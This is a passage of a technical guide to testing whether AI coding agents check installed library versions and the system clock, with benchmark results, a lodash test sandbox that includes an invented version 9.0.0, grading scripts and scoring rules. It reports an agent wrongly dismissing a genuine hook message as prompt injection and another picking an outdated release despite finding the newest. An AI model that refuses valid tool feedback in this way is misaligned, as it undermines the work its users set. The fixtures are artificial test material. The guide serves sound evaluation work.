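A project's *manifest*, the file that lists the libraries it needs, may not show which versions are installed, because an entry such as `numpy>=1.24` allows many versions. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) therefore separately lists the libraries that a manifest declares, those installed on the machine, and those the program loads when it runs.

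The commands that look up the newest release query a *registry*, an online service that distributes packages. The registry returns the release that is newest on the real date, whatever the sandbox clock shows. If the clock is set to a past date, the tester can find the right answer from the release dates that `npm view lodash time` lists. For a date in 2031, the tester has to run a local registry and decide what it contains.

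An agent that edits an existing project usually needs the installed version of a library, while one that adds a library usually needs the newest release that works with the rest of the project. The first situation seems much more common. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them and added a new dependency in only 1.3%.

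### Code written for a different version

*GitChameleon* (2024) used 116 problems to test whether models could write code for a particular version of a library. Its successor, *GitChameleon 2.0*, by Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), has 328 problems covering versions of 26 Python libraries released from 2014 to 2023. Each prompt names the version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version. One problem asks for a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw`, which that version replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

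The best models, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about half of the problems on their first attempt. Those scores are over a year old. The models also had the required version number, so failing to look it up did not cause their mistakes.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including newer ones, without tools on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The table gives average scores for functions that stayed the same in every version and for functions that were added, changed or removed.

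| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

In a code-completion task, describing what the missing function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but adding the library's version number did not raise it further. This may partly be because more than 80% of the functions in that task were the same in every version, so the version number rarely affected the right answer. Another task, in which models listed a function's parameters from memory, gave stronger evidence that they confuse versions. Typically, 6% to 14% of the parameters they listed belonged to another version.

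Telling a model what has changed may not be enough either. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) told 11 older models about 270 recent library changes. On average, the models tried to use the change in 75% of their programs, and only 43% of those programs ran. Adding the library's documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), which found that models used outdated functions at rates of 25% to 38%, is from the same period.

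Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent inspects an installed package only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and that an old function that still runs reveals no such gap. They did not test agents, but *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that behaved this way. It assumed that a project used a newer setting of Django, a web framework, and searched for evidence of that setting before checking which version was installed. In a similar failure described in *SetupX* (2026), an agent tried to install a program with the machine's default Python 3.11, which could not read the program's newer syntax. Another agent noticed the requirement early and set up Python 3.13.

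The wrong version of a library does not always produce an error message. In lodash 3.10.1, `_.sample(list, 3)` returns three random items. In 4.17.21, the same call ignores the 3 and returns one item, and returning several requires a new function, `_.sampleSize`. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat plugin for choosing a coffee shop. After the plugin was upgraded from the older version to the newer one, the call still ran, but the plugin stored an empty list of places and failed six of its tests.

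### Old versions of new dependencies

Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The models answered without tools, so every version number came from memory. All ten tended to choose versions released well before their own training cutoffs, with median gaps of 9 to 31 months.

Both ends of that range are doubtful, because the researchers got six of the cutoffs, including the two used here, by asking the models. The nine-month gap belongs to Kimi K2.5, whose self-reported cutoff was April 2024 although it came out in January 2026. If that date is too early, as many models' self-reported cutoffs are, the real gap is longer. GPT-5.4's median choice was about 16 months older than its training data, and this figure is firmer because it uses a published cutoff.

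About 11% of the library references matched no release that had ever existed, though roughly one in twelve of these involved a wrong package name. Several models gave version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, whose real version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74.

The format of the request also mattered. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries when asked for one beside each import, but for only 6% when asked for a manifest. Requiring a version number can therefore lead the model to give a remembered one that it would otherwise have left out. If the model leaves it out, the package manager normally installs a recent release.

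Sharma and colleagues tested agents that could look up versions. They wrote 60 requests for features, such as a script for heavy matrix calculations, without mentioning any library. They ran each request three times with each model, using Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the OpenCode harness. The table shows how often agents excluded the newest release when they declared the expected dependency.

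| Source of the dependency | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well where they could add a library with a command such as `npm install` or `uv add`, which finds the newest release automatically. A tester should count this as a lookup, like `$(date +%F)` in a file name. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote tags like `actions/checkout@v4` from memory when the newest release was v7.0.1. The overall rates fall to 10% and 22% when GitHub Actions is excluded.

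For Maven, the difference between the agents matches how often they queried the registry before writing the manifest. Opus did so in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14, mostly for one framework. Even when DeepSeek looked up versions, it twice used a search service with an out-of-date index. In another run, it found that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

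An old version can also be the right choice. Both agents used an older release of a Go package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. A scorer that accepts only the newest release would mark this as an error, so the tester should either choose tasks without such constraints or accept any version that a constraint justifies.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of the dependency versions that agents selected in real projects, compared with 1.6% of those that people selected. Fixing these vulnerabilities required a major upgrade in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the people's. The agents and people may have worked on different kinds of project, so the comparison does not show that agents choose worse versions for the same task.

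### Newer versions that a model rejects

Sharma and colleagues also built a tool, YUL, that blocks an outdated version and returns the newest one to the agent. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in 2 Maven runs, DeepSeek treated this message as a possible prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist", although v7 did exist. In another it sensibly checked the suggested releases against GitHub's own records and accepted them.

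Opus showed no such suspicion, but it also ran in a different harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, a check set up by the user, and its system prompt tells the model to treat such feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without explaining where it came from. Some of DeepSeek's caution was reasonable, but it was wrong to treat the absence of v7 from its memory as evidence that v7 did not exist.

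An agent can make the same error with the names of language models. If its training data ended in January 2026, it might find `claude-opus-5-5` in a settings file, mistake it for a typo and change it to an older name. A tester can check for this by asking for an unrelated change to the file and then seeing whether the name is still there.

### A test with three installed versions

The change to lodash's sampling functions makes a convenient test. Current models were probably trained on far more code for version 4 than for version 3, though a baseline should confirm that they use `_.sampleSize` by default. The tester prepares three copies of the sandbox, each with a different version of lodash. One is an invented version 9.0.0 that renames `sampleSize` to `sampleMany`, which a model cannot have learned as part of lodash.

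| Installed version | Call that returns three items | Result of `_.sampleSize(list, 3)` |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10.1 | `_.sample(list, 3)` | Error |
| 4.17.21 | `_.sampleSize(list, 3)` | Three items |
| 9.0.0 (invented) | `_.sampleMany(list, 3)` | Error |

An agent that relies on memory should pass only with version 4.17.21, and one that always writes code for the newest release will fail with 3.10.1. To pass with all three versions, an agent must adapt to the installed library.

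The tester installs the library before disconnecting the network and changing the clock. These commands create the copy with 3.10.1:

```
mkdir -p /work && cd /work
echo '{"private": true, "dependencies": {"lodash": ">=3"}}' > package.json
npm install --no-save --no-package-lock lodash@3.10.1
cat > pick.js <<'END'
const _ = require('lodash');
exports.pick = list => {
  // return three different random items from list
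};
END
```

The manifest allows any version from 3 upwards, so reading it does not reveal the installed one. For the other two copies, the tester changes the version in the third line to 4.17.21. One of these copies then needs the following commands to become 9.0.0:

```
cd /work/node_modules/lodash
sed -i 's/4\.17\.21/9.0.0/g; s/sampleSize/sampleMany/g' \
  package.json README.md *.js
mv sampleSize.js sampleMany.js
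rm ../.package-lock.json
```

In each copy, `npm ls lodash` should print the intended version. The agent then receives the same request every time:

> Complete pick() in /work/pick.js, using lodash's own sampling function.

Reading the version number may be enough for 3.10.1, if the model remembers the old function. For 9.0.0, the agent also has to inspect the library, for example by searching `lodash.js` for "sample". The tester can add runs in which the prompt states the version, as in the four matched conditions for date tasks. If an agent still fails with 3.10.1 in those runs, looking up the version number would not have been enough for it to succeed.

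After the run, the harness copies `pick.js` into a fresh copy of the same sandbox, so that any change the agent made to the library itself has no effect. It then runs this script with the name of the correct function, such as `node check.js sample` for version 3.10.1:

```js
const fs = require('fs');
const source = fs.readFileSync('/work/pick.js', 'utf8');
const { pick } = require('/work/pick.js');
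const list = ['a', 'b', 'c', 'd', 'e'];

let ok = new RegExp(`\\b${process.argv[2]}\\(`).test(source);
for (let i = 0; i < 100; i++) {
  const got = pick([...list]);
  ok = ok && Array.isArray(got) && got.length === 3
    && new Set(got).size === 3 && got.every(x => list.includes(x));
}
console.log(ok ? 'pass' : 'fail');
```

If `pick()` calls a missing function, the script stops with an error, so the harness should count anything other than "pass" as a failure. The hundred repeats catch an agent that makes three separate single-item draws, which works in every version but sometimes returns duplicates. The search for the function's name catches an agent that shuffles the list instead of calling a sampling function.

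### Separating a prior check from a recovery

An agent may write `_.sampleSize`, run the file, get an error that no such function exists, and only then inspect the installed library. Its final code passes, but this is *recovery*, because the agent assumed a version and corrected itself after the error. In a *prior check*, the agent inspects the installed library before writing any code.

To count them separately, the harness saves a copy of `pick.js` after each change and runs the script on the first and last copies. It also searches the log for an inspection before the first change:

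```python
import re
LOOK = re.compile(r"npm.* (ls|list)|node_modules/lodash|require\(\W+lodash")

def checked_first(calls):
    for kind, text in calls:   # kind is "write" if the call changed pick.js
        if kind == "write":
            return False
        if LOOK.search(text):
            return True
    return False
```

The function checks for a write before it checks for an inspection, because an agent that prints the version and writes the file in one command has chosen its code before seeing the output.

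| Checked first? | First version of the code | Final version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Pass | Prior check |
| No | Pass | Pass | Correct from memory or by luck |
| No | Fail | Pass | Recovery |
| Yes | Fail | Pass | Recovery after an insufficient check |
| Yes or no | Pass or fail | Fail | Failure |

Suppose an agent does 50 runs with lodash 3.10.1. In 18 runs it inspects the library before writing code, and its first attempt works. In the other 32 it first tries `_.sampleSize` and gets an error, which it fixes in 26 runs. The final pass rate is 88%, but the agent checked first in only 36% of runs. Its recovery rate is 26 out of 32, or 81%.

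The distinction matters because an agent needs to see an error to recover from it. With 4.17.21 installed, an agent that wrote `_.sample(list, 3)` would get no error message and might never notice the mistake. Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a failed test and let them try again. Success on the hidden tests rose from 44% to 68% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 49% to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success on the test whose error they had seen rose more, from 50% to 79% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 56% to 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

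In another of their experiments, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40% to 44% of the problems without a sandbox and 51% to 55% with one that contained the right libraries. The agents might have used the sandbox to inspect the libraries or only to try their code, and the scores alone don't distinguish between the two. To test only whether an agent checks the libraries before writing code, a tester can let it read files but not run anything, so that it can't use errors to correct its code.

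Rules of this kind also work on large collections of logs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses fixed text patterns to label each step of an agent's work, with a separate label for an edit that leads to an import error. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) applies a rule-based program to 143,209 runs, matching every tool call with its output. Fixed patterns miss unusual commands, so someone should read a sample of the runs that the program marks as unchecked.

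## Scoring the answers and finding the cause of an error

A script can grade the lodash test because the finished code either works or fails. A date can be wrong in several ways, so in a clock test the tester should record which date the agent used in each run and whether it had read the clock first.

### Five classes of answer

With the sandbox clock at 14 March 2031, every answer falls into one of these classes:

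| Class | What the answer matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The sandbox clock | 14 March 2031 |
| Default date | A date from the baseline | January 2026 |
| Other supplied date | Another date in the prompt or files | 2 September 2029, from the changelog |
| Other error | None of these | 14 April 2031 |
| Abstention | No date given | "I have no way to know today's date" |

In an incidental task, the tester works out which date would have produced the result, as with the list of names in the passport task.

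A program can sort most answers, but it will probably miss some abstentions because models phrase them in many ways. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) used similar classes for factual questions where a tool's answer could disagree with the model's memory. They compared their program's labels with human labels on 167 replies. The program recognised every reply that repeated the tool's answer and 94% of those that kept the remembered one, but only 71% of the abstentions. A person should therefore read at least the replies that the program labels "other error".

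Varlamov and colleagues also had a category for replies that mentioned both answers, which is useful when the prompt and the clock disagree. Their human annotators generally preferred replies that pointed out a disagreement to replies that chose one source without saying so.

The harness also records whether the model received the clock's date before it first used a date, because an agent may save a misdated file and only then run `date`. The tester should search the tool results for the clock's date rather than search the log for the command, since `date -d '2026-01-15'` prints 15 January 2026 whatever the clock shows. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, from 2026, lists wrong arguments and misread output among the causes of conflict between tools and memory. The tester should also count commands such as `$(date +%F)`, which insert the clock's date directly.

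Suppose that model A does 200 runs in which the clock works but the prompt doesn't mention it, each with a different random date:

| Class | Read the clock first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 147 | 3 |
| Default date | 2 | 18 |
| Other supplied date | 1 | 3 |
| Other error | 6 | 0 |
| Abstention | 1 | 19 |

Counting successes from the answers alone would give 150, including three runs in which the agent never read the clock. Because each run used a random date, those three answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses, and the tester should look for another source of the date. Counting every run with a clock reading in the log would give 157, including ten in which the agent didn't give the right answer.

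### When abstention deserves credit

Whether an abstention earns credit depends on what the agent could have found out.

| Situation | How to record an abstention |
|---|---|
| No clock, and no date in the prompt or files | Correct |
| Working clock | Failure to look |
| Every way of reading the clock fails | Correct, if the agent tried |
| Two dates conflict and nothing shows which is right | Correct, if the agent reports the conflict |

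*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, has similar rules. An agent that silently picks one of two conflicting sources has not abstained. If the task involves an action that depends on the conflict, the agent must also not take it, so an agent that warns about conflicting dates but still deletes the "expired" files would get no credit.

The benchmark's rule for broken tools applies only if the agent has no alternative, and in a sandbox it usually has several. If `date` fails, the agent can get the time from Python or create a file and read its timestamp, and it should get full credit for finding the date that way. A tester who wants to check whether the agent abstains when `date` fails has to block those methods too.

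### Estimates labelled as estimates

A reply such as "Probably late 2026, but I can't check" is between an answer and an abstention. If the model has no date source, this reply is more useful than "I don't know", provided the estimate allows for the time since training. The tester can count it as an abstention and record the estimate separately. If the model has a working clock, the reply is a failure to read the clock, like any other abstention.

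An estimate should earn no extra points for being right. If right estimates earned a point and wrong ones had no penalty, a model could avoid every penalty by adding "this is an estimate" to all its answers.

The label marking a date as an estimate also has to stay with the date. If an agent tells the user that it is estimating the date but saves the list as `expired-2026-01-15.txt`, the tester should score the file as wrong, because anyone who opens the folder later will see an ordinary date.

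Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't cover every reply. A model can also express uncertainty by leaving out details or asking a question. For example, a model can correctly say "It is later than January 2026" from its training cutoff alone, and if it has no date source, that answer deserves the same credit as an abstention.

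### A penalty for wrong dates

The percentage of correct answers treats a wrong date and an abstention alike, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and then scoring each reply as follows:

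- correct: 1
- abstention: 0
- wrong: −t/(1 − t)

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. The version in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also gives 3.

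Now suppose that model B does the same 200 runs as model A and never abstains.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Score per run at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 30 | 20 | 75% | (150 − 3 × 30)/200 = 0.30 |
| Model B | 160 | 40 | 0 | 80% | (160 − 3 × 40)/200 = 0.20 |

Model B is more accurate, but model A has the higher penalised score. If B behaves like A except that it guesses where A abstains, ten of its 20 guesses were right. Guesses that are right half the time raise the score only if t is below 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 both models score 0.60. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so A scores −0.60 and B −1.00, both below the zero that a model would score by always abstaining.

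The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong date would do. For example, a misdated note matters less than a deleted file. A tester who can't settle on one threshold can report the score at several.

Real models can also rank differently depending on whether they are scored by accuracy or by number of errors. Kalai and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

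They also gave the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule in the prompt. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by always abstaining. Abstaining is a poor strategy in a clock test if the clock works, because an agent that reads it can score close to 1.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model knows when to guess. That works for a direct question about the date. But if a task only incidentally depends on the date, a warning about wrong dates gives away that the date matters, which the model should have to notice for itself. In that case, the tester should leave the penalty out of the prompt and apply it only when scoring, or test the warning as a separate condition.

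An abstention also scores zero under the rule, even when abstaining was right. The tester should therefore report the abstention rate separately for runs with no date source.

### How much 200 runs can show

Model A's success rate over many more runs might not be exactly 75%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

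[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 150 correct answers in 200 runs, the interval is about 69% to 80%. For model B's 160, it is about 74% to 85%. The observed difference in accuracy is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. The difference in penalised score is 0.10, with a margin of about 0.30. So these runs don't reliably show which model is better by either measure. Reducing the margin for the penalised score to 0.10 would take about nine times as many runs.

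The Wilson interval is also useful for perfect results, which are common with easy date questions. If an agent succeeds in all 20 runs, the Wilson interval is about 84% to 100%, while the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width.

These calculations assume the runs are independent. If a tester runs one task 200 times, the interval describes that task, not date tasks in general. Varlamov and colleagues accounted for this by grouping the replies to each question when they calculated their intervals. They also tried three wordings of the instructions, and no ranking of the models held for all three.

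### Finding out where an agent went wrong

For each wrong answer, the tester can locate the fault in three steps.

1. **Search everything the model received before it first used a date.** If the clock's date isn't there, the agent did not look, or it looked and got an error. Repeating the task with a sentence about `date` in the prompt shows whether a reminder is enough.
2. **If the clock's date is there, copy the conversation up to that point and ask for today's date.** If the agent gives a different date, it disbelieved the clock or overlooked the reading. Its reasoning, where visible, may show which. The tester can also repeat the task with the clock only a few weeks ahead of the real date. If the error disappears, the distant year was probably the problem.
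3. **If the agent gives the right date in the copy, it had the date and misused it.** The tester can then repeat the task with the comparison already made, as in "Dev's passport expired nine days ago". If the agent now succeeds, it went wrong in comparing or calculating.

Of model A's 30 wrong answers, 21 came from runs in which it never read the clock, so a reminder to read it might fix most of them. Three matched the default date or another supplied date even though the model had read the clock, which suggests that it disbelieved or overlooked the reading. The other six matched no available date and probably came from a miscalculation.

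The tester should score the reasoning and the final reply separately. Su and colleagues describe a benchmark called TIMEBench that gives credit for noticing an expired deadline in either one. Under that rule, many of the agents in their own appointment study would have passed despite giving outdated advice. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites similar findings about unreliable tools, in which agents noted a conflict while reasoning but still put the tool's wrong output in their answers.

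### Seen but not used

An agent that has the clock's date but uses another one may have ignored the clock's date without judging it wrong. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that returned the solution, but it called the command in only 0.5% of runs.

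For runs in which an agent saw a solution but didn't use it, the researchers had another language model read what the agent wrote after seeing it. That model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 50% of these runs, and mentioned it without planning to use it in another 45%.

They then checked whether the agent could use the file when its attention was drawn to it. The agent used the file in 37% of runs without any added message, in 53% when a message asked it to reflect on what it had just seen, and in 95% when it was told to find and run the file. A tester can do the same with a date by adding a request to reflect just after the first tool result that contains the date.

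The comparison with clocks is loose. An agent comes across a file called `solution.sh` by chance and may have learned to leave it alone, whereas an agent that runs `date` is looking for the date. The results are most relevant to dates that an agent sees in passing, such as timestamps in a directory listing.

### "Is 2027 next year?"

In January 2026, several AI systems gave wrong answers to this question. Futurism and Mint reported these replies:

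| System | Current date it gave | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 January 2026 | No, then corrected to yes |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 2026 | No, then corrected to yes |
| Google's AI Overview | 2026 | No, next year is 2028 |
| Google's AI Overview, on another occasion | 2025 | No, next year is 2026 |

A scorer that read only the first word would mark all four replies wrong for the same reason. But the reply in the bottom row followed correctly from the wrong year, so supplying the right date should fix it. The other three systems had the right year and misused it. Claude's reply, for example, began with "no" and then gave next year as 2027.

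The error may occur because a language model writes its reply in order. Claude and ChatGPT both wrote "No" before they wrote the year, and both corrected themselves soon after. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the articles quote only one reply of each kind. Futurism also found that Gemini 3 answered correctly.

In a conversation, the tester can accept the corrected answer and record that the model first got it wrong. An agent doing a task may already have acted on its first answer, for example by making a booking, so the tester should score the action.

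### What a pass supports

If an agent does well when nobody mentions the clock, the result supports only the claim that this model, in this harness and on tasks like these, usually gets the date before using it. Further comparisons can test broader claims.

| Doubt about the pass | Comparison | Result that would support the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the clock but not other facts about its surroundings | Date tasks, and similar tasks that depend on an installed version, free disk space or a settings file | It passes only the date tasks |
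| It runs `date` out of habit | Tasks that need the date, and tasks that don't | It reads the clock equally often in both |
| It accepts whatever a tool returns | A working clock, and one that shows 1 January 1970 | It reports 1970 as the current year |
| The result depends on the harness | Two models, each in the same two harnesses | The scores change with the harness |

There is little direct evidence on whether checking the clock carries over to looking up other facts. The closest evidence comes from Engländer and colleagues, who trained one copy of a model on command-line tasks and another on software repairs, then measured how often each used a planted solution.

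| Test | Copy trained on command-line tasks | Copy trained on software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 50.3% | 47.5% |
| Software repairs | 14.8% | 21.5% |

Each copy did better on its own kind of task, and the researchers concluded that this sort of curiosity does not transfer. The evidence for that is weak because the differences between the copies are small, some of the figures come from a single training run, and the comparison leaves out the model before this training. The kind of task made a larger difference. Both copies used the solution two to three times as often on command-line tasks as on the other kind, so a rate from one environment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

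Varlamov and colleagues trained small models to keep a correct remembered answer when a tool returned a wrong one, and some of the improvement carried over to a different set of questions. But the training could also make other behavior worse. One version of Mistral 7B kept its correct answer in 53% of cases, up from 11%, but followed a correct tool in only 58%, down from 86%. It abstained after a tool error in 16% of cases, down from 74%. If a developer has trained a model to read the clock, the tester should therefore also run it with no date source and with a broken clock.

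A model could learn to run `date` out of habit at the start of every session, without recognising which tasks need it. The normalized alignment rate that Cheng and colleagues used for repeated tool calls can detect this. It averages the percentage of tasks needing the date in which the agent reads the clock and the percentage of other tasks in which it doesn't. An agent that reads the clock in 95% of tasks that need the date and 94% of those that don't has a rate of ½ × (95% + 6%), or 50.5%. If it read the clock in only 5% of the tasks that don't need the date, its rate would be 95%.

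A low rate isn't a fault in itself, because running `date` takes a fraction of a second. Running it out of habit causes errors when the command reads the wrong machine's clock, or when a session continues past midnight and the agent never checks again. The tester can include both situations, and can also disable `date` to see whether the agent finds the time another way.

An agent that repeats every tool result will pass any test with a working clock. The four instruction-tuned models that Varlamov and colleagues tested came close to this. Before extra training, they followed a correct tool in 86% to 93% of cases where their own answer was wrong. When the tool was wrong and their own answer was right, they kept their answer in only 7% to 17% of cases. These models have 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may be better at telling when a tool is wrong. An agent whose clock reads 1970 should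 report that the clock is wrong.

The same model can score differently in different harnesses. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-6 Astra finished on time in 61% of runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, although the choice of model had a larger effect overall. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate ranged from 35.0% to 42.5% across five harnesses.

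Tools and settings can matter as much as the harness. When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a file-editing tool as well as a command line, it solved more software repairs, but its use of the planted solution fell from 17% of runs to 11%. On Terminal-Bench, raising its reasoning setting from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11% to 37%. At the high setting, its use of the solution was 37% with a prompt to investigate every file it found and 23% with a basic prompt. An agent with a dedicated calendar or file tool might likewise check the clock less often than one with only a command line, so a tester should measure the set-up that people will use.
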